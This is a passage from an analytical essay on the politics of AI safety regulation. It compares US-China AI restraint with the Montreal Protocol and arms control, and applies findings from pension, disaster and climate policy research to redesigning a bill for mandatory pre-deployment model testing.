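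But DuPont could replace CFCs with another product that cooled a refrigerator about as well. Nobody has a safer substitute that offers everything a more capable AI model would, so restraint may cost much more than the $21 billion that the United States expected to spend on protecting the ozone layer. The private benefits of restraint are also disputed, whereas by 1987 most scientists had accepted that CFCs damaged the ozone layer.

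Trade penalties would also be harder to use than they were under the Montreal Protocol. Countries outside the protocol wanted to keep trading with its members, but the United States already restricts China's access to chips because the two countries are competing. It would have to offer to relax those restrictions in return for restraint, which Congress would resist. Restricting chips also gives the United States less leverage as China makes more of its own. "China makes chips too," Trump said after Shenzhen, although Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are many years behind.

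AI resembles climate change in that a slowdown would impose costs across much of the economy, on everyone who hoped to use or sell better models, while the danger remains uncertain. But an agreement on frontier AI could achieve a great deal with only two countries, whereas a climate treaty needs dozens of large emitters. Olson thought small groups were much better at supplying shared benefits, so in this respect AI should be the easier problem.

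The number of countries matters less if they are military rivals. Germany can cut its emissions without becoming more vulnerable to attack. But a state that restrains its AI developers may fall behind in cyberwarfare and intelligence, so the loss from restraining alone could be far greater than the 2 in the game. This makes arms control a closer comparison than either environmental treaty.

Arms control has worked best where cheating was easy to see. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile launchers, and each could count the other's by satellite. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature the same year, provided for no inspections, and the Soviet Union joined it while secretly running an enormous biological weapons programme.

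Frontier AI falls between the two. The largest data centres use as much electricity as a city, so satellites can find them, and governments can trace shipments of advanced chips. But nobody can tell from outside whether a data centre is training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions, and better algorithms let developers do more with fewer chips. The understanding on military AI would be even harder to check, because an army could show inspectors a person at the controls and later change the software so that it no longer needs one.

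Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". He thought Trump found it easier to approve talks because he was confident in the American lead, which suggests that Trump might be less willing if China caught up.

Less ambitious agreements have better prospects. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. A government benefits from testing its own models well even if the other government doesn't, and a hotline costs almost nothing and could prevent a war. Neither needs much verification, unlike a limit on training. Trump and Xi are expected to meet next at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes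 linger*, and they will still have to settle what counts as an incident.

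## Design features tested on climate and disaster policy

A sponsor can get a failed safety bill passed by dropping its most expensive duties, as Senator Wiener did between SB 1047 and SB 53. Other changes, such as choosing a trusted agency to run the policy or adding a benefit people notice early, might win support without weakening a bill so much. Few experiments have tested such changes on AI policy, and those by Lundgren and Tallberg and by Gallego and colleagues left out timing and cost. The best evidence comes from research on pension, flood and climate policy, where governments also ask people to pay now for a gain that is distant, shared or both.

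### Credible delivery

People may reject a long-term policy because they care less about the future than the present, or because they doubt that the government will deliver what it promises. It matters which is the main obstacle, because a sponsor may be able to reduce doubt but can do little about impatience.

Alan Jacobs, whose work on pensions set out the conditions for long-term policy, and J. Scott Matthews surveyed 1,067 Americans about a plan to reform Social Security, the public pension system (*Does Timing Matter?*, 2008). The plan would immediately raise taxes and cut pensions slightly, to avoid a larger tax rise and pension cut later. Each respondent read that the larger losses were either 5, 10 or 40 years away.

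On a scale from 0 to 1, support was 0.10 higher when the benefit was 5 years away than when it was 40 years away, about the same as the difference between people with and without a college degree. Delay therefore reduced support, but people did not ignore the future. In some versions, the promised benefit grew with the delay to keep the rate of return constant. Jacobs and Matthews found no sign that this made people more willing to wait, though that estimate was imprecise. If the same holds for AI, telling voters that a distant catastrophe would be enormous may not make up for its distance.

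The evidence on doubt is less direct. Jacobs and Matthews told some respondents that experts agreed the plan would work, but this barely changed how likely people thought it was to succeed. They then compared respondents by how much they trusted the government with money. Among those who thought the government wasted a lot of tax revenue, willingness to pay was 18 points lower on a 100-point scale when the benefit was 40 years away instead of 5. Timing made no detectable difference among everyone else.

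This result is weaker than it looks because two other questions about trust in government showed no such pattern, and the 18-point gap comes from respondents who had not read the experts' assurance. People who distrust the government may also differ from others in ways the survey did not measure. The published article, *Why Do Citizens Discount the Future?* (2012), added a second round of interviews and reached a similar conclusion. It attributes much of the preference for early benefits to uncertainty about whether policies work and whether politicians will keep their commitments, and finds little evidence of impatience.

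Jacobs and Matthews then ran three experiments that varied who would deliver a policy, and summarised them in *Why citizens don’t like paying for public goods* (2015). In the first, respondents considered raising the gas tax by a few cents per gallon to repair roads and bridges. Support was a third higher when local governments or the Army Corps of Engineers would manage the repairs than when Congress would. Among conservatives, support doubled when local governments replaced Congress. Each person read a randomly assigned version, so this is much better evidence that trust matters than the comparison in the pension survey.

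The other two experiments tested budget rules. Putting the new tax revenue into a separate fund for one purpose made people more willing to pay, for goods as different as environmental protection and border control. Handing the budget decisions to unelected, non-partisan officials had little effect on willingness to pay. This evidence suggests that independence alone does little to reassure the public, though many proposals for AI oversight assume that an independent regulator will. People seem to want a body they already trust, or a rule that stops anyone from spending the money on something else.

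A later survey suggests that impatience does play a part. *Ready When the Big One Comes?* (Bechtel and Mannino, 2021) reports that, among 2,618 Americans, more patient people were more willing to invest in disaster preparedness. On a 100-point scale, the most patient group's support for a proposed flood dam was six or seven points higher than the least patient group's. Political trust made no significant difference, but it could work in two directions, since people who trust the government may expect generous help after a flood and see less need for a dam. Whatever its cause, the penalty for delay seems modest. Christensen and Rapeli also found only a slight preference for earlier rewards in *Immediate rewards or delayed gratification?*, a conjoint experiment with benefits that could be several elections away.

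### Credit for prevention

Even if voters want prevention, politicians may gain nothing from providing it. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested this using the five US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They compared changes in each county's vote with changes in federal spending there. This removes the effect of anything constant about a county or common to the whole country in a given year.

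Disaster relief spending won votes for the president's party. Raising it from $1 to $10 per person in a county added about 0.8 percentage points to the party's vote share, or roughly $27,000 per extra vote. Spending on preparedness, such as flood control, won no detectable votes. Over the same two decades, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

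Healy and Malhotra estimate that voters reward the wrong kind of spending. A dollar of preparedness prevented about $7.37 of damage within one four-year election cycle. They assumed that money could earn 4% a year elsewhere and that flood defences and similar projects lose 6% of their effectiveness each year, so each cycle's savings are worth about 68% as much as those of the cycle before. The savings over all cycles total roughly $15 per dollar spent. The next dollar would probably save less than the average one, because governments tend to start with the most urgent projects, but it could save much less and still prevent more damage than it cost.

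They also tested several reasons why voters reward relief. Spending in the year before an election won about as many votes as spending over three years, so voters did not seem to be thinking only of the last few months. Jacobs and Matthews reply that a difference of two years is too small to reveal much about how people value the future. Larger preparedness projects did no better than small ones. The clearest difference was that relief paid directly to individuals won votes, while relief for shared purposes, such as clearing debris, did not.

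That result fits poorly with the claim about immediate, local benefits. Clearing debris from a town's streets visibly helps its residents within weeks. If even this wins no votes, voters may credit politicians only for benefits they receive individually. The data can't show whether individual payments for prevention would win votes too, because only 0.4% of preparedness spending went to individuals.

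*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) finds that voters support disaster prevention, disputing the idea that they care only about relief. In two large national surveys, most Americans wanted more spending on prevention even at the expense of relief or other programmes, and they rewarded hypothetical candidates more for prevention than for relief. Support for prevention persisted after respondents read arguments for putting relief first, and even among people who distrusted the government. Ballot measures on disaster prevention were as likely to pass as others.

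The two studies can both be right because they measured different things. Healy and Malhotra measured votes after real spending that many people may never have heard about, whereas a survey tells respondents what a candidate has done. News crews film a president handing out aid after a hurricane but rarely film a levee that held. Gasper and Reeves (2011) support this explanation in *Make It Rain?*, which found that when a president refused a governor's request for disaster aid, voters punished the president and rewarded the governor. People evidently respond to a decision that is public and easy to attribute.

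Politicians may also misjudge what voters want. Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor found that voters were more interested in preparedness than legislators expected, according to the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*. Gilens and colleagues found that people who learned what their state spent thought, on average, that it should spend about six times as much on both preparedness and relief. A legislator who wrongly believes that prevention is unpopular will not advertise her work on it, so voters will not hear of it and she will keep her mistaken belief.

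Bechtel and Mannino tested whether information could increase support for prevention by asking people to divide $100 million between preparedness and relief. Respondents given no further information allocated an average of about $44 million to preparedness. Others first read that more preparation could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion, and they allocated about $5 million more, a fairly small increase for such a dramatic example. It is more striking that even the uninformed group wanted to spend almost half the money on preparedness, when the federal government was spending about thirty times as much on relief as on preparedness.

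A second experiment varied the price of a dam that would prevent $20 million of flood damage. Support was less than 5 points higher on a 100-point scale when the dam cost $2 million than when it cost $14 million. Voters in this study were therefore not very sensitive to cost, unlike the companies that fought over AI bills in Sacramento and Denver. Lowering the cost of a frontier AI bill would probably reduce developers' opposition more than it would increase public support.

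Bechtel and Mannino found that personal experience of a disaster made no consistent difference to support for preparedness, whether they measured experience by people's own reports or by official records of nearby damage. But a disaster that dominates the news can change policy for a while. In 2006, the year after Katrina, 64% of California voters approved $4.1 billion of borrowing for flood control. The margin was even larger in Los Angeles County, although most of the money would go elsewhere. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairing the levees and pumps as one of the top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% named flood protection as their top concern. The questions differed, but such a large fall suggests that a policy's sponsor has a year or two at most to make use of a disaster.

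### Co-benefits

A co-benefit is a more immediate or local benefit that a policy brings in addition to its main aim. For example, closing a coal plant slows global warming slightly for everyone, but it also makes the air much cleaner for people living nearby. Those people could, in principle, support the closure without caring about the climate.

*Co-benefits of addressing climate change can motivate action around the world* (2016), by Paul Bain and colleagues, surveyed 6,196 people in 24 countries. Participants who expected action on climate change to bring economic and scientific progress, or to make their community more caring, were more willing to act. These beliefs predicted action about as well as the belief that climate change was important. The pattern was similar among people who doubted that climate change was real.

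But the survey could not show that beliefs about co-benefits caused people to act, because someone who already likes climate policy may expect it to bring other benefits. Thomas Bernauer and Liam McGrath tested the causal claim in *Simple reframing unlikely to boost public support for climate policy* (2016). They gave Americans different justifications for the same climate policies, including economic gains, better health and stronger communities. None of these produced more support than the usual argument about climate risks.

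The experiment is better evidence about messages, but people who truly expect a local gain may still be more willing to act, as the survey suggests. A few sentences in a questionnaire are unlikely to convince anyone that a carbon tax will make their town friendlier. Cleaner air after a plant closes might convince people of a local benefit, but neither study followed people who had received one. Similarly, a press release describing frontier AI testing as good for local jobs will probably achieve little. A sponsor would do better to find a benefit that the tests actually bring to someone.

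### Participation and cost-sharing rules

People may refuse to pay for a shared benefit if they expect other countries to free ride. Rules on membership, cost-sharing and penalties can reassure them by making the agreement seem fair and by making it more likely to work.

In *Mass support for global climate agreements depends on institutional design* (2013), Michael Bechtel and Kenneth Scheve tested how an agreement's design affects public support, using a conjoint experiment with about 8,500 people in France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. The proposed agreements varied in their cost to households, how countries would divide the costs, how many countries would join and what would happen to those that missed their targets. People preferred agreements that cost less, included more countries, divided costs according to familiar ideas of fairness and imposed a small penalty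 on countries that missed their targets. These preferences were similar in all four countries, although overall support for climate action differed.

The results on membership and enforcement resemble what Gallego and colleagues later found for AI agreements, which is some reason to think they apply to AI. There is less reason to think the results on cost do, because a treaty on frontier AI would impose its costs mainly on developers. Households would notice those costs only indirectly, if prices rose or better models arrived later.

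People who prefer broad agreements may still support one that has few members or that some members break. In experiments in China and the United States, Liam Beiser-McGrath and Thomas Bernauer found that learning other countries were failing to keep their promises did little to reduce support for the Paris agreement (*Commitment failures are unlikely to undermine public support for the Paris agreement*, 2019). The public in these two countries, the leading AI powers, may therefore care less about free riding than their governments do. If so, a rule that makes one country's duties depend on another's would be more useful for persuading officials and companies than voters.

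### Compensation

Governments can also pay people back for the cost of a policy. A carbon tax raises the price of fuel, but if the government returns the revenue in equal payments, a household that uses less fuel than average gets back more than it pays. Economists have long hoped that such payments would give these voters a reason to defend the tax.

*Limited impacts of carbon tax rebate programmes on public support for carbon pricing* (2022), by Matto Mildenberger and three colleagues, studied the two countries that had tried such rebates nationally. It followed a panel of Canadians through five surveys, before and after Canada introduced its tax and rebate in 2019, and surveyed a large sample in Switzerland. In both countries, many people did not know about the rebate, and those who did tended to underestimate it. This is understandable in Switzerland, where the rebate arrives as a discount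 on health insurance.

Telling people how much they really received in carbon tax rebates raised support for the tax modestly in Switzerland, but in Canada it may have reduced support, especially among Conservative voters. People's views of the rebate depended more on their party than on whether they gained from it. Canada stopped charging the tax to consumers in April 2025, after the Conservatives had campaigned against it for years. Many things contributed to that decision, but the rebates had not won the tax enough support to save it.

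One reply is that the payments were badly designed and a clearly labelled cheque would work better than an insurance discount. Healy and Malhotra's result on individual relief payments gives this some support, but it may not apply to carbon rebates. A relief payment follows a loss that nobody blames on the payment, whereas a carbon rebate comes with a tax that people notice every time they buy petrol.

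Compensation might work differently for frontier AI, where the cost falls on a handful of companies that employ accountants. A developer will notice a saving of $10 million wherever it appears. If one federal test replaced three sets of state duties, for instance, developers would know what they had gained. Whether that would be enough to win their support depends on how strict the federal test is.

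### Redesigning mandatory pre-deployment testing

Suppose a senator wants to require developers to have their most capable models tested before release. The tests would check whether a model can help with biological weapons, whether it can hack computer systems, and whether people could lose control of it. Her first draft resembles the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, and she makes four changes to it.

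The revised bill offers an early, visible benefit. Tests of an AI model's hacking ability can reveal flaws in software that hospitals and water companies already use. The bill requires the testing body to warn the affected organisations, and to help small ones fix the flaws, before the model's release. A county hospital could receive its first warning within months of the law taking effect, whereas people would not see a catastrophe that the law had prevented.

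The pension experiment suggests that an earlier benefit adds some support. But warning a hospital is more like clearing debris than sending a cheque, so patients probably won't reward anybody for it when they vote. The change is more likely to win support from hospitals, which are organised and employ people who know what a cyberattack costs. They could lobby to keep the programme, much as bail insurers helped to pass Idaho's law on pretrial algorithms. No experiment has tested this, so it is an inference from Olson's argument and one rather unusual case.

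The bill's first draft let a future official choose the testers. The revised bill names the body that will run the tests and puts developers' testing fees into a fund that the body can spend only on testing. Experiments by Jacobs and Matthews support both changes, although in those experiments the public paid rather than companies.

Choosing the body is harder, because the senator can't assume that voters will trust an agency just for being independent. To find out which body they do trust, she could run an inexpensive survey that describes the same bill with a different body in charge each time. If the most trusted body isn't the most competent one, she could have it oversee the programme and hire specialists to run the tests.

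**Duties triggered by capability.** Under the revised bill, every large model gets a quick screening, and only those that show dangerous abilities need the full test. As an invented example, suppose companies release 20 large models in a year, a screening costs $200,000 and a full test costs $5 million. Fully testing all 20 would cost $100 million. If three show dangerous abilities, screening all 20 would cost $4 million and fully testing the three would cost $15 million, for a total of $19 million.

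This change is aimed at companies, since the dam experiment suggests that voters would hardly notice the saving. A capability threshold would also address Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 covered models because of their size, but only if the bill screened small models for dangerous abilities too, which would raise the cost again. No experiment shows that capability thresholds win support, and they also carry a technical risk. A screening that misses a dangerous ability exempts the model that most needs a full test, so the testing body should run the screening, not the developer.

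**Conditional international commitments.** Domestic testing begins regardless of what other countries do. The revised bill adds a three-month wait before the release of any model that fails the screening, but this stricter rule starts only when China adopts an equivalent one. Similarly, the Montreal Protocol could take effect only once countries responsible for two thirds of CFC consumption had joined.

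Bechtel and Scheve's results suggest that people prefer agreements that other countries join, but their experiment did not test conditional duties or include China. Conditional duties may reassure companies that fear losing a lead, but they may also give both governments an excuse to wait for each other. The senator should therefore put nothing essential in the conditional part.

| Change | What studies support | What remains inference |
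|---|---|---|
| Early warnings for hospitals and utilities | Earlier benefits win somewhat more support | Hospitals would notice the benefit and defend the law |
| A named body with its own fund | A trusted manager and a dedicated fund make people more willing to pay | An AI testing body could earn the same trust |
| Full tests only above a capability threshold | No experiment, though cheaper AI bills have met less resistance | Developers would accept the law, and screening would catch dangerous models |
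| A stricter duty once China matches it | People prefer broad climate agreements with penalties | China would respond, and neither side would use the condition as an excuse |

No study has tested the four changes together, and they could interfere with each other. A bill with a screening stage, a dedicated fund and a clause about China is harder to explain than a ban, which gives opponents more to attack.

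### Diversion and symbolic policy

The main objection to this kind of redesign is that the added benefit may draw resources away from the measure's original purpose. Suppose the testing body has 40 specialists, and 25 of them work on warnings to hospitals. A hospital director who gets a late warning will call her senator, but nobody outside the testing body will know if a test for biological weapons is superficial. When the budget shrinks, the head of the testing body therefore has a strong reason to protect the warnings and cut the tests for biological weapons. Healy and Malhotra's findings suggest that elected officials would encourage this, because they too gain more from providing help that somebody receives than from preventing harm. Colorado's legislators made a similar choice in 2026, when they kept the notices that individuals would see and dropped the duty to look for discrimination.

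A measure can also become symbolic without anybody diverting its budget. In *The Symbolic Uses of Politics* (1964), the political scientist Murray Edelman argued that governments often pass a law to reassure a worried but unorganised public, while organised groups get what they want through the way officials apply it. Frontier AI safety is especially vulnerable to this because most voters can't judge whether a test was rigorous. A body that publishes impressive reports could calm them while missing the dangers that led to the law. A weak law might be worse than none if it removed the pressure to pass a better one.

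Supporters of co-benefits can reply that the danger depends on how closely the added benefit is tied to the main purpose. Warnings about software flaws come out of the hacking tests, so the body can't issue good warnings if it stops testing properly. AI lessons for schools, funded by the same bill, would have no such connection to the tests and would compete with them for money. But the warnings don't depend on the weapons tests, so those tests would need their own protection, such as a fixed share of the fund and a rule against releasing any model above the threshold until they are complete. Outside reviewers could check some of the results without publishing dangerous details.

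The reply is less convincing over a longer period, because a later legislature can keep the warnings and repeal the rest. Visible benefits do not reliably protect a programme from cancellation either. In the late 1990s the US government's disaster agency gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million to prepare for disasters through Project Impact, which worked closely with local leaders and businesses. Participants valued the programme, and the change in the Democratic vote between 1996 and 2000 was 1.9 points more favourable to the party in those counties than elsewhere, although Healy and Malhotra warn that other differences between the counties could explain this. The next administration cancelled the programme in February 2001, on the day of an earthquake near Seattle. Project Impact was later credited with reducing the damage from that earthquake.
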